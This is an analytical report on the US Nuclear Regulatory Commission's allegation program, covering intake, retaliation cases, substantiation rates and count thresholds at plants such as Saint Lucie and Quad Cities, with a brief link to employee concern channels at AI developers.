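# Nuclear allegation programs and employee safety concerns as indicators for AI oversight

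## Why would a regulator count employees' safety concerns?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors, fuel plants and other users of radioactive material. Licensees, the companies that hold these licences, have the main responsibility for running their sites safely, but the NRC also takes reports directly from people who work there. A control-room operator or contract welder who thinks something at the site is wrong can tell the agency, anonymously if necessary. *Management of Allegations* (2024), the directive NRC staff follow when they receive such a report, calls it an *allegation*, meaning an assertion, not yet established as true, that something in a regulated activity is improper or inadequate.

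The NRC evaluates allegations individually and also counts them. It updates its published figures every month, and once a year its staff review five years of figures, mainly to find sites that stand out rather than to add up faults. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 explains that staff concentrate on reports from current and former employees, contractors and anonymous sources, because these may point to a reluctance to raise concerns inside the company. A jump in these reports at one site gives the agency a reason to ask whether people there are afraid to speak.

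### Who sees a hazard first

The NRC typically keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and other inspectors visit during the year. Nilsen (2026), in the CNN article *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, quoted an NRC staff member on the limits of inspection: "No one's going to catch everything". A site with two reactors may have 800 to 1,000 people on it. NRC rules require licensees to look for deficiencies, and the companies hire quality-assurance, radiation-protection and security staff partly to do so. Other workers find faults because they handle the equipment every day.

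Workers don't see everything either. The same staff member told Nilsen that inspectors had found things the plants had missed, some of them significant. So a regulator wants both inspections and workers' reports. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, NRC staff have proposed changes that, with others approved earlier, would cut annualized inspection hours by 38 percent, from 2,018 to 1,245. Inspectors would then have less time to find problems that workers have kept quiet about.

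A second reason to care about what workers say is timing. People who study safety distinguish *lagging* indicators, which record harm after it has happened, from *leading* ones, which change beforehand. Injuries and radiation releases are lagging indicators, and they are rare at nuclear plants, so they are a poor way to tell a site in slow decline from one in good order. Even broader ratings give most sites similar scores. The Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC has used since 2000 to inspect and rate operating reactors, draws on inspection findings as well as events, and for 2025 it put 90 of 95 reactors in the top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

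A technician may notice that a pump is wearing and report it before the pump fails or is repaired. The report comes after the fault begins but before any accident, and employees' willingness to speak might change earlier. This timing makes reports attractive to count, and it explains why NRC guidance to licensees describes performance indicators in general as measures that "give an early sign of problems". Whether counting reports does give an early sign has to be established with evidence.

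### Safety culture and the freedom to speak

In broad terms, a regulator hopes to detect *safety culture*. The NRC's 2011 *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines this as the core values and behaviours that come from a shared commitment, by leaders and individuals, "to emphasize safety over competing goals". Those goals are mostly production, schedule and cost. The statement lists nine traits of a good safety culture, including a questioning attitude, respect at work, leaders whose decisions show a commitment to safety, and an environment in which people can raise concerns.

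That trait has its own, older policy. After the Millstone plant in Connecticut retaliated against whistleblowers, the NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) set out what the Commission expects of a *safety-conscious work environment*. In such an environment, employees can take a concern to their managers or to the agency and not worry that anyone will punish them for it. The company encourages concerns, reviews them promptly, ranks them by their potential importance for safety, resolves them, and tells the employee the outcome in good time.

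A technician with nothing to fear may still stop reporting if the last four reports led to nothing. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) similarly states that willingness to speak also depends on how well the company resolves concerns. It also notes that people often treat "safety culture" and "safety-conscious work environment" as synonyms. They are different, because a plant could have a workforce that speaks up freely and managers who still put output first.

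In its 2024 directive, the NRC uses the term *chilling effect* when an event, interaction, decision or policy change leads people to perceive that someone is discouraging or suppressing safety concerns, even if nobody is. A company may dismiss an employee for good reasons unrelated to safety and still silence colleagues who know that the employee had complained. For that reason, the NRC suggested in 1996 that managers tell the other employees, as far as privacy and the law allow, that they had reviewed the case and why it was not retaliation. Once the effect reaches several people, crews or levels of the organisation, the agency calls it a *chilled work environment*. The NRC describes the harm as the potential loss of "a valuable source of information for improving safety".

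Retaliation is illegal, but employees' fear of it does not by itself violate any rule. The NRC expects every licensee to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, but no regulation requires one, so NRC staff cannot issue a notice of violation when a licensee falls short. In October 2000, NRC investigators finished an inquiry at the University of Missouri's research reactor and confirmed that staff were reluctant to take safety concerns to management for fear of retaliation. The NRC told the university that the investigators had identified no violation of its requirements. An agency that tracked only violations would not have recorded the problem. The NRC does consider confirmed problems of this kind when it assesses a site, but it first has to learn that they exist.

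### Most concerns never reach the regulator

The NRC designed the system so that it would hear only a small part of what workers notice. Employees ordinarily tell a supervisor or enter the problem in the site's corrective action program, a formal system that tracks each issue from discovery to resolution. Some people won't want to do that, even at a well-run plant. The 1996 statement lists other routes that licensees have used: a manager with an open-door policy, the quality-assurance group, an ombudsman, or an *employee concerns program*, where staff can ask for an impartial review outside the chain of command. The NRC recommends that companies consider these alternatives but does not require them. When it asked for comments on a draft in 1995, some respondents questioned whether employee concerns programs were needed and whether they helped safety culture.

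Employees may go to the NRC at any time, but the agency expects that they will normally have told their employer first, or will tell it at the same time, because the company knows the plant and has the people to fix problems. The Commission wanted workers to treat the NRC as "a safety valve" and not as an alternative place to take every concern.

Perhaps one in a hundred concerns raised in the nuclear industry, or fewer, reaches the NRC. According to the 1996 statement, the industry raises and resolves "hundreds of concerns" daily, and even 200 a day would be 73,000 a year. In 2024 the NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, materials facilities and their vendors, each typically containing one to three concerns. The comparison is rough because the figures are 28 years apart and "hundreds" is imprecise.

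### What a count can mean

This is where counting gets difficult. The number of reports that arrive through any one channel is the product of four things:

*reports received = problems × share noticed × share of those that staff raise × share of those that go to the channel being counted*

Each factor changes for different reasons. The number of problems depends partly on how much work is going on. At Vogtle in Georgia, where a large workforce was building two new reactors, onsite sources sent the NRC 38 allegations in 2021 and 4 in 2024, after construction had ended. The share of problems that staff notice depends on their training and what they have access to. They raise a smaller share when they are afraid or think speaking up is futile. The last factor rises when people distrust their own company and falls when they don't know that the outside channel exists. Counting rules also matter,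 because the NRC doesn't normally treat a matter as an allegation if it is already in the licensee's corrective action program, unless someone asserts that the licensee is handling it badly.

Take three invented sites. Each has 100 problems, and at each the staff notice 80 of them. At site A they raise half of what they notice and send 10 percent of that outside. Staff at site B raise 30 percent and send 40 percent of it outside. At site C people are frightened: they raise 5 percent, and again 40 percent of that goes outside. (The outside shares are far higher than the nuclear industry's, to keep the numbers readable.)

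| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems noticed | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Raised anywhere | 40 | 24 | 4 |
| Raised inside the company | 36 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| Raised with the regulator | 4 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Noticed and never raised | 40 | 56 | 76 |

A regulator that had only the fourth row would worry about B and feel best about C. Yet at C, 76 of the 80 problems that somebody has noticed go unmentioned. The NRC's view that a large number of onsite allegations may mean the climate is at risk is right about B when compared with A, but it would not flag C. Some real sites have very low counts. Onsite sources at Seabrook in New Hampshire made one allegation from 2020 through 2024, and that number alone doesn't show whether the workforce was contented or silent.

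The NRC interprets allegation counts in two ways in its 2024 trends report. It treats a high count at a single site as a possible sign of fear, but in the conclusions staff cite allegation trends, along with inspection findings, as a sign that workers overall are willing to raise concerns. Both readings can be right because they concern different factors in the product.

The *external share*, which is reports to the regulator divided by all reports, is 10 percent at A and 40 percent at both B and C, so it distinguishes A from the other two. The total number of reports, internal and external, distinguishes B, with 24, from C, with 4. In 2005 the NRC recommended something close to the external share when it suggested that licensees compare the number and trend of NRC allegations with those of concerns raised internally. It also suggested watching the percentage of concerns that are anonymous,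 but warned that "No single indicator is sufficient" and that no absolute measurement marks an unhealthy environment. An outsider who wants to calculate the external share also needs the internal figures, which the licensee holds.

Total reports and the share that go outside still can't show whether a site has few problems or a frightened staff. Total volume worked in the example only because all three sites had the same 100 problems and staff noticed the same 80 percent. A small, well-run site with 10 problems, where staff notice 80 percent and raise half of those, also produces 4 reports, the same as C. If 10 percent of those reports go outside, the external share would distinguish the small site from C, but a frightened site whose staff also distrusted the regulator would have a low share too. The two counts can isolate only the choice of channel. They can't separate the number of problems,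 the share noticed and the share raised. That takes other evidence, for example from asking staff whether they would speak or inspecting the site for problems they didn't report.

Yearly allegation counts vary a good deal by chance. The median operating reactor site had three onsite allegations in 2024. If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, site C, which averages 1.6 a year, would match or exceed site A, which averages 4, in about one year out of five. Real reports probably cluster, since one bad decision can upset a whole crew, and that would make single years even less reliable. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists 3 allegations in 2022 at Wolf Creek, an ordinary plant in Kansas, followed by 2 in 2023, 3 in 2024 and 6 in 2025, so the doubling in the last year came from only three more reports.

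The formula also assumes that every report concerns a real problem, but the NRC substantiated an average of about 22 percent of reactor-related concerns over the five years to 2024. Some of the rest were mistaken and others were too vague to check, so the count can rise even when hazards don't. This matters less to a regulator interested in the safety climate, because a worker who is wrong about a hazard may still have had a reason for not asking a supervisor about it.

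Staff at companies that build the most capable AI systems may also notice hazards before any outside body does. California's SB 53 requires the largest of these companies to offer an anonymous channel for concerns, which will produce some counts. Those counts, or surveys of staff, could warn that safety is losing ground to competing goals only if someone can tell a site A from a site C at an AI developer.

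## What happens to an allegation made to the NRC?

Suppose a contract electrician at a reactor phones the NRC with three complaints: cables in a safety panel run too close together, an inspector signed a form for a check of that panel that nobody carried out, and the company laid the electrician off after he told his foreman about both problems. NRC staff would record one allegation with three concerns and handle each concern differently. The directive that NRC staff have followed since January 2024 covers nearly every step of this process.

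### The first thirty days

Any NRC employee can receive an allegation, so the agency trains all of them to recognise one, normally within 30 days of their starting work. Staff won't accept information "off the record". The person raising a concern doesn't have to show that it is serious, because the NRC has no threshold for accepting a concern that fits its definition of an allegation. Staff can even open an allegation based on a newspaper article or social media post.

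If a caller refuses to give a name, the person answering can note the number from caller ID but has to tell the caller, and asks whether the NRC may call it if safety requires. If staff can't reach the caller, they can't ask follow-up questions or send a letter. The caller can still call back for an update after proving they are the original caller, for instance with a code phrase agreed on during the first call.

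Within five calendar days, the employee should send a written account of the call to an Office Allegation Coordinator, who manages allegations for one of the agency's regional or headquarters offices. Some complaints leave the system at this point. Those about NRC staff go to the agency's Inspector General, and those about ordinary workplace hazards are a matter for the licensee and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department.

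The coordinator then convenes an Allegation Review Board, made up of a senior manager as chair, the coordinator and at least one other person from the responsible office. It normally meets within 30 days of the call. The board judges how much each concern matters for safety, decides who will check it and sets a completion date. Before the board meets, staff generally do nothing to test the allegation and don't mention it to the licensee. But they can act at once on what the NRC calls an *overriding safety issue*, which is an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both.

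Within the same 30 days, the electrician should receive a letter restating his concerns, which lets him find out early if staff have misunderstood him.

### Who learns the caller's name

NRC staff share an alleger's name only with colleagues who need it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, a guide from an advocacy group that has long monitored nuclear safety, describes inspectors checking allegations without knowing who made them. But the directive lets a manager give assigned staff identifying details if they can't evaluate the concern otherwise. The NRC neither confirms nor denies to the licensee or the public that someone is an alleger, and its inspection reports address the issue without mentioning a complaint.

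The NRC's protection of an alleger's identity has exceptions, which staff must explain to the alleger. The NRC may have to disclose a name because of a court order, a freedom-of-information request, an enforcement hearing or an overriding safety issue, and its investigators may disclose one to pursue deliberate violations. Someone who won't talk on those terms can ask for *confidential source* status, which comes with a signed agreement. The NRC ordinarily reserves this status for people who would otherwise withhold the information.

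To investigate why a company dismissed a worker, the NRC has to tell the employer who complained. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* (2023), the agency normally doesn't investigate a retaliation concern if the worker wants to stay unnamed. It also doesn't accept a retaliation claim from a third party as an allegation, so a colleague can't make one for the worker. Workers who are too frightened to be identified are therefore largely missing from the NRC's retaliation cases.

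### Inspection, investigation or a letter to the company

For the cables, the board could send an inspector or ask engineers to review the drawings. The signed form may involve *wrongdoing*, which the NRC defines as a violation of its requirements that is deliberate or results from careless disregard. Such concerns go to the Office of Investigations, whose agents are federal criminal investigators. If they substantiate the case, they inform the Justice Department, which may prosecute. NRC engineers normally coordinate with the investigators before they inspect anything or contact the licensee, to avoid alerting the people involved.

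The board can also send the licensee a *request for information*, in which it describes the concern without naming the alleger and asks the company to investigate and report back in writing. Under the directive, staff should do this "whenever possible and appropriate". The NRC reasons that the licensee can reach the equipment and people quickly, and may learn something about its own safety culture. Staff should make reasonable efforts to tell the alleger before sending the request.

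Outside an overriding safety issue, four conditions generally rule a request out:

- the details would identify an alleger who hasn't accepted that risk;
- the company could use what it learned to compromise an investigation or inspection;
- the allegation is against senior managers, or against the people who would receive the letter;
- the information came from a federal or state agency that objects to its release.

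If the electrician was one of two people who ever opened that panel, the first condition would probably keep the NRC from writing.

Whistleblower advocates have objected to this practice. After a panel discussion in February 2009, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, wrote to the NRC about its policy at the time of referring "as many allegations as possible" to licensees. POGO wanted the agency to refer as few as possible, and said the staff's interim guidance was a step in the right direction but didn't go far enough. The NRC issued a revised directive in November 2010. The 2024 version has the four conditions and the softer wording, but under it the NRC still prefers to ask the company.

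The objection has some force. The electrician called the NRC because his foreman had done nothing, and a request for information may send the question back to the foreman's employer. The NRC says its staff don't take the reply on trust. Licensees should explain how they kept the review independent and how they chose the number of people to interview, and NRC staff should verify some part of the response. That check can be a full independent inspection, but the directive also allows checks as light as confirming that the documents the company cites exist and apply. The protection against a self-serving answer therefore depends on which check the staff choose. Comparing substantiation rates for concerns that licensees reviewed and concerns that NRC inspectors reviewed would help settle the argument, but the NRC trends report for 2024 has no such breakdown. The comparison would also need care,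 since boards don't assign cases at random.

### The closing letter

The NRC aims to finish simple cases that involve neither wrongdoing nor retaliation within six months. Once an allegation is older than that, the board generally reconvenes about every four months to review it, and the alleger should receive a status update at least every 180 days.

Staff can't close the electrician's allegation until they have closed all three concerns. The letter he then receives should set out each concern, what the NRC did about it and what it concluded. If the company answered a request for information, the letter should also describe that answer and the NRC's own view of it. A security guard may learn much less, because when a security concern might point to a weakness at many sites, the letter repeats the concern but gives no details of the evaluation or conclusion.

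An alleger who thinks the NRC got it wrong can write back. The board then has to meet again, and the agency should normally reply within 30 days.

### Retaliation cases

The NRC uses *discrimination* to mean retaliation, which occurs when an employer takes an adverse action against an employee at least partly because the employee did something the law protects. Protected activities include telling the company or the NRC about a suspected violation, testifying before Congress, and refusing to take part in something illegal after telling the employer that it is illegal. Adverse actions include dismissal, a missed routine pay rise, a worse appraisal, a transfer to a less desirable job and even verbal counselling.

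Under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, a worker who faces retaliation for raising a safety concern can bring a claim before the Labor Department, which can order remedies such as reinstatement and lost wages. The NRC has its own employee-protection rules based on section 211, including 10 CFR 50.7 for reactors and parallel rules for other licensees. Under these rules the agency can penalise the employer and, as the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* explains, sometimes the individual responsible, but it can't get the worker their job back.

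So the electrician may need both agencies. He has 180 days from the layoff, or from notice of it, to file a written complaint with the Labor Department, but an NRC investigation can take up to a year. If he waits for the NRC's result before filing, he will probably lose his claim to a remedy. NRC staff are supposed to warn him about this.

Before it investigates, the NRC asks whether he has made a *prima facie* showing, meaning that the facts he gives support a reasonable inference of retaliation. He has to supply facts that indicate four things:

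1. He engaged in protected activity.
2. The employer took an adverse action against him.
3. The people responsible for that action knew about the protected activity.
4. The protected activity was at least part of the reason.

He could show the first two with a dated email and a layoff notice. The last two concern what managers knew and why they acted, and the company holds most of that evidence. A contractor laid off with forty others at the end of a project may struggle to prove the fourth, even if managers put him on the layoff list because he complained.

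A worker who passes this test is normally offered mediation, which the NRC calls early alternative dispute resolution. If both sides accept, a neutral mediator helps them try to settle, ideally within 90 days, and either side can leave at any time. The 180-day limit for the Labor Department keeps running during mediation. If they settle, NRC lawyers check the agreement for terms that would restrict the worker from raising safety concerns, and the agency then drops the matter without investigation or penalty. If they don't settle, or the worker declines mediation, the Office of Investigations can take the case.

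The NRC argues that a settlement repairs the damage to a workplace sooner than an investigation would. A settlement can also give the worker money or a job, which the NRC can't. But it produces no official finding on whether the company retaliated, so a regulator that looks back over its findings for signs of trouble will see none at that site.

The NRC can also act before any retaliation happens. If a worker credibly fears retaliation and agrees to be identified, the agency may tell senior managers that it knows about the situation and will monitor it. It has been less willing to make new rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC in August 1999 to require licensees to train supervisors in the employee-protection rules. The NRC passed the issue to a task group set up in April 2000 to review its handling of retaliation. In March 2003 the Commission rejected a staff proposal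 to write regulations on the safety-conscious work environment and asked for guidance on good practice instead.

### How the cases turn out

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, slightly fewer than the 268 in 2023. The number of separate concerns fell more sharply, by 12 percent. Allegation totals for both years were well above those for 2020 to 2022, and annual totals over the five years ranged from 170 to 270.

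These totals include more than reports from workers who come forward. When a licensee's managers report possible wrongdoing by their own staff, the NRC logs that as an allegation, and its *Allegation Manual* (2016) has separate instructions for these reports. They made up 48 percent of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024. NRC inspectors who suspect wrongdoing can also add to the total. The totals leave out complaints about licensees in the 39 Agreement States, which have taken over the regulation of many radioactive materials from the NRC. The 13 state programs that the NRC and its partners reviewed in 2024 had received 182 allegations in a fiscal year.

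Retaliation was the largest single category of concern, although wrongdoing was larger once the NRC included falsified records and counterfeit parts. Chilling effects came third.

| Share substantiated | 2023 | 2024 | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26% | 18% | about 22% |
| Materials licensees | 56% | 39% | about 47% |

Some of the 2024 materials concerns were still open when staff compiled these figures, so that year's rate may change.

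Few retaliation concerns reach a finding. In 2024, only 41 percent of those about reactors met the prima facie test, up from 39 percent the year before. By 30 April 2025, the NRC had closed 26 percent of the cases that met it, and in 83 percent of those closures the worker had withdrawn after an offer of mediation or an investigation. The report gives percentages without counts. The smallest whole numbers that fit are 23 cases, with six closed and five of those withdrawn. If those are the actual counts, one or two more workers persisting would have changed the percentages noticeably.

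Mediation settled few disputes that year. The NRC offered it 18 times, and eight of those offers led to mediation. By mid-April 2025, one of the eight had ended in a settlement, in a dispute that began before 2024, and two were still open. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled.

By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any retaliation concern from 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, shows that the office closed 25 discrimination investigations, up from 18 the year before, and opened 23, up from 19. It closed 62 investigations of all kinds and reached a conclusion in every one within 12 months, against a target of 90 percent. The report doesn't show how many of the 62 investigations the office substantiated, or how many of the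 25 discrimination investigations, which a worker deciding whether to come forward would most want to know.

### What a low substantiation rate can mean

NRC staff may find that a worker's facts are true but don't amount to a safety problem or a violation, and they record such a concern as unsubstantiated. They close other concerns for lack of information, or because the worker gives up or settles. The 78 percent figure therefore doesn't show that 78 percent of people who complain about reactors are wrong.

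An investigation can uncover a problem even when it doesn't substantiate the allegation. In one case in the fiscal 2025 report, someone alleged that trainee reactor operators had deliberately signed off on watches they hadn't completed. Investigators found insufficient evidence that anyone had done so deliberately, but they did find widespread misunderstanding of the rules on training records, which plant managers would want to know about regardless of intent.

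The kind of concern also affects whether an allegation is substantiated. An inspector can measure the distance between two cables, but to substantiate retaliation an investigator has to establish a motive. This may partly explain the gap in substantiation rates between reactors and materials licensees. For several years, many materials complaints came from consumers who had seen radioactive products for sale online, and those listings are easy to check. In 2024, fuel plants, which resemble reactors in size and complexity, again became the largest source of materials allegations, and the substantiation rate for materials allegations fell. This is weak evidence for the explanation because it covers only one year and some cases are still open.

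The share that proves true also depends on whether you count allegations or the individual concerns within them. The trends report applies its reactor rates to "allegations" in one place and "concerns" in another, and the two rates can differ a lot. If each concern independently had a 22 percent chance of proving true, an allegation with three concerns would have a 53 percent chance of including at least one that did (1 − 0.78³). If only the electrician's concern about the cables were substantiated, the case could appear as substantiated in a table of allegations and as mostly unsubstantiated in a table of concerns.

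The NRC does not count most faults that are already in a company's corrective action program, so the concerns it does count are probably weighted towards ones that the worker and the company disagree about. These are harder to substantiate than a report of a worn pump.

A low rate could also mean that the NRC doesn't look hard enough, as POGO's complaint about referrals would suggest. The rate alone can't show whether that is true. To find out, independent reviewers would have to re-examine a sample of closed cases and see how often they reached a different result.

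The number of substantiated allegations can also change without a similar change in the number of reports. Onsite sources made 11 allegations about Columbia Generating Station in Washington State in 2022 and 13 in 2023. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*, which covers outside sources as well as workers, lists one substantiated allegation for 2022 and four for 2023. With numbers this small, chance could explain the difference.

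Workers can have good reason to be afraid even when none of their complaints is substantiated. NRC staff closed all the 2024 discrimination concerns from the Saint Lucie plant in Florida as unsubstantiated. In the same year, an NRC inspection confirmed that senior managers' behaviour had left most of the plant's operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns up their chain of command.

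## When does the number of allegations prompt a closer look?

Onsite sources at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant sent the NRC between one and five allegations a year from 2016 through 2023, then 20 in 2024. To decide when a number like that calls for a closer look, NRC staff take the median number of onsite-source allegations across operating reactor sites that year. They multiply it by a factor that rises with the size of the site, since larger workforces normally send more reports. Any site that exceeds its threshold gets a deeper review of its climate for raising concerns.

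| Size of site | Multiple of the median | Lowest count that prompts a review if the median is 3 | The same if the median is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 | 7 | 5 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 | 14 | 10 |

In 2024 the median was three, so a site with two reactors needed more than nine allegations to prompt a closer look. Saint Lucie easily passed that threshold, and Quad Cities in Illinois, another two-reactor site, also passed it when its allegations rose from 3 to 11. No other site passed its threshold. Sequoyah in Tennessee had 8 allegations with two reactors, and Harris in North Carolina had 6 with one.

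The rule only selects sites for staff to review, and it carries no penalty. Staff can also review a site below the threshold if its allegations or inspection findings worry them. The median suits this purpose because an extreme count at one site hardly changes it. If Saint Lucie's workers had sent 200 allegations instead of 20, the median would still have been three, while the average would have risen from 3.3 to about 7.

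The median depends on how the NRC treats sites with no allegations. The appendix to its 2024 trends report lists 47 operating sites with at least one onsite allegation, and their median is three. Another eight operating sites had none. Counting those eight as zeros lowers the median to two, and four more sites then qualify for review: Sequoyah, Harris, Columbia, and Davis-Besse in Ohio. The NRC doesn't say that it left out the zeros, but a median of three fits the figures only if it did. According to the NRC's *Statistics on Allegations*, the agency's public tables list only licensees that received allegations, which may be why the zeros are missing. Omitting them excludes any site where workers have stopped raising concerns.

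### The two reviews in 2024

Three-quarters of the Saint Lucie allegations came from the licensee's employees. Contractors sent about a fifth, mostly during outages, when a plant shuts down for refuelling and maintenance and extra workers arrive. The NRC counted ten concerns about a chilling effect, six about discrimination and five about the corrective action program. Most were about the operations department, whose staff run the reactors, and a fifth were about chemistry.

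Interview results differed sharply between parts of the plant. Inspectors spoke to 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that they felt free to raise concerns, though most were hesitant to take nuclear safety concerns to the employee concerns program. In operations, a separate team interviewed about 75 people and found the chilled environment already described. The Tributary, a Florida news outlet, reported from the inspection findings that some employees were too scared to file anonymous complaints online, in case someone recorded their IP addresses, and passed concerns to a union representative instead. When several people speak through one representative, a regulator may count only one allegation, or none.

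The 12 interviews are weak evidence about the other departments. If inspectors spread them evenly, they spoke to three people in chemistry. If a fifth of the chemistry staff had been afraid to speak, three people picked at random would have included none of them about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

The annual count of allegations didn't prompt the inspection at Saint Lucie, which ended on 28 June 2024, halfway through the year. An NRC spokesman said in Straight Arrow News' *Florida nuclear plant workers feared retaliation over safety concerns* that the company had identified the problem first. Individual allegations may have helped prompt the inspection, since many of the chilling-effect concerns arrived in the first quarter. But the NRC had already confirmed the problem the rule was meant to help staff find by the time they could apply it to the full year.

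The 11 allegations about Quad Cities came in at a steady rate, and eight were from employees. Security was the most common subject in the first and last quarters. The only allegation of a chilled work environment was anonymous and too vague to evaluate. In late 2024, inspectors held interviews and focus groups with 179 people from five departments and judged the climate adequate. They had also followed up a concern about the climate in August 2023, though there were only three onsite allegations that year. In 2024 they found that the company had dealt with the earlier findings.

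The company's employee concerns program also received more nuclear safety concerns in 2024 than in 2023. Internal and external reports therefore both rose, which suggests that Quad Cities staff noticed more problems or became more willing to raise them. If workers had only lost trust in the company, internal reports should have fallen as external ones rose.

By June 2026, the NRC had substantiated and acted on seven of Saint Lucie's 2024 allegations but had substantiated none from Quad Cities, according to its *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*.

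The NRC's trends reports for 2020, 2022 and 2024 describe six reviews that followed high allegation counts, if Vogtle's two new reactors count as one site. NRC staff reviewed the Vogtle construction site for 2020; Vogtle again, Columbia and South Texas for 2022; and Quad Cities and Saint Lucie for 2024. They concluded that workers were generally willing to speak up at Columbia, Quad Cities and, both times, Vogtle. South Texas had problems that the company was still addressing, and Saint Lucie had a chilled department. Finding problems in two of six reviews is a reasonable yield for a screen if the reviews are inexpensive. Because the reviews covered only sites with high counts, we can't calculate from them how many sites with lower counts also had staff who were afraid to speak up.

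### Could a high count be luck?

Suppose nothing changes at a site from one year to the next. Its workers send reports independently of each other, at a steady average rate. The number in any one year will still vary, and it follows what statisticians call a *Poisson distribution*. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly *k* reports in a year is

*P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!*

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. With an average of three, the probabilities of zero to six reports are:

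| Reports in a year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.0% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 5.0% |

These add up to 96.6 percent, leaving about 3.4 percent for seven or more. So a one-reactor site that averages three allegations a year and has nothing wrong with it would get a review about one year in thirty. The US has about 20 one-reactor sites. If they all averaged three allegations a year, chance alone would trigger about two reviews every three years.

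Two-reactor sites are less likely to prompt a closer look by chance. A site that averages three allegations a year will receive 10 or more in about 0.1 percent of years, or once in 900 years. The probability would be 0.03 percent for Quad Cities' 11 allegations and less than one in ten billion for Saint Lucie's 20, so on this model neither count was due to chance.

The assumption that reports are independent is weak, because one event can prompt several. At Columbia, onsite allegations rose from 3 in 2021 to 11 in 2022. Radioactive material had got into the air there in mid-2021, and several workers had taken it into their bodies. Many of the 2022 concerns were about radiation protection. River Bend in Louisiana had 1 allegation in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 3 in 2024. The NRC substantiated and acted on eight of the ten, but it notes that one action may cover several allegations on the same matter,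 so all eight may have been about one problem.

An invented site might still average three allegations a year but receive them in threes, because an average of one event a year upsets people and each event produces three reports. The number of events follows the Poisson formula with an average of one. Reaching seven reports takes at least three events, which happens in 8 percent of years. Reaching 10 takes at least four events, which happens in 1.9 percent of years, about 17 times as often as the site would reach 10 if reports were independent.

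Quad Cities' 11 allegations would also take four events, which makes that count much less remarkable under this model. With about 30 two-reactor sites in the country, you would expect a count that high somewhere every couple of years, so clustering is a plausible explanation. Saint Lucie's 20 would take seven events in one year. The odds against that are still about 12,000 to 1, so clustering is a poor explanation for its count.

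A cluster of allegations can still be worth investigating. If ten people call about one decision by a plant manager, the regulator has effectively learned of one problem, but it may be serious, and staff have to read the allegations to find out.

### What happens the year after

| Onsite allegations | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
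| Quad Cities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Columbia | 0 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| River Bend | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Watts Bar | 6 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Harris | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Vogtle construction site | 24 | 38 | 28 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

In 2023, the median was also three. Under the 2024 multiples, Columbia, River Bend and Watts Bar in Tennessee would have exceeded the threshold in 2023. Their counts all fell by more than half in 2024, as did those at Saint Lucie and Quad Cities in 2025.

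Some of this fall would have happened without the extra attention. Sites picked because they have just had an exceptional year will usually have a more normal one next, a pattern statisticians call *regression to the mean*. To measure the effect of a review, the NRC would need to compare sites just above the threshold for review with similar sites just below it, and two or three reviews a year are too few for that.

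Saint Lucie's drop from 20 allegations to 2 is even harder to interpret, because workers would send few allegations if they trusted their managers again or if they had given up on raising concerns. In March 2025, NRC inspectors returned to the plant, reviewed two independent assessments of its culture, and spoke to 29 people, most of them from operations. They found no new safety culture problems, which makes recovery the more likely explanation.

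### The size of the workforce

The Vogtle construction site had more onsite allegations than any operating plant in 2020, 2021 and 2022. In 2021 it had 38, while the two older reactors on the same grounds had one. As construction wound down and many of the workers left, the construction site's count fell to 28 in 2022, 5 in 2023 and 4 in 2024.

The multiples in the rule are meant to correct for this, and they do so well within a certain range. With a median of three, the threshold is 7 reports at a site of 700 people, 10 at a site of 1,000 and 14 at a site of 1,400, which is one report per hundred people in each case. The threshold stops rising above that size, so at a construction site with 5,000 workers it would still be 14, or about one report for every 360 people. Nobody would worry about a plant with 800 staff and 3 allegations, but if the 5,000 workers reported at the same rate, they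 would send about 19 reports and the site would get a review.

The NRC says its staff consider temporary increases in workforce when they apply the rule, but it doesn't explain how. Dividing each allegation count by the number of people on site that year would be simpler, if licensees supplied the headcounts.

The size of Vogtle's workforce doesn't answer every question about the site. In 2020, its construction workers accounted for 32 percent of all discrimination concerns about reactors, and a quarter of the concerns about chilled work environments were about Vogtle. The NRC still concluded that workers there weren't hesitant to raise safety concerns, which could be true given how large the workforce was.

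Allegation counts are less useful when workforces are small. In 2024, no NRC-regulated fuel plant received enough allegations for the agency's staff to find a pattern. The NRC doesn't publish counts for most other materials licensees because their workforces are so small that a count could help an employer work out who had complained.

### Whose normal?

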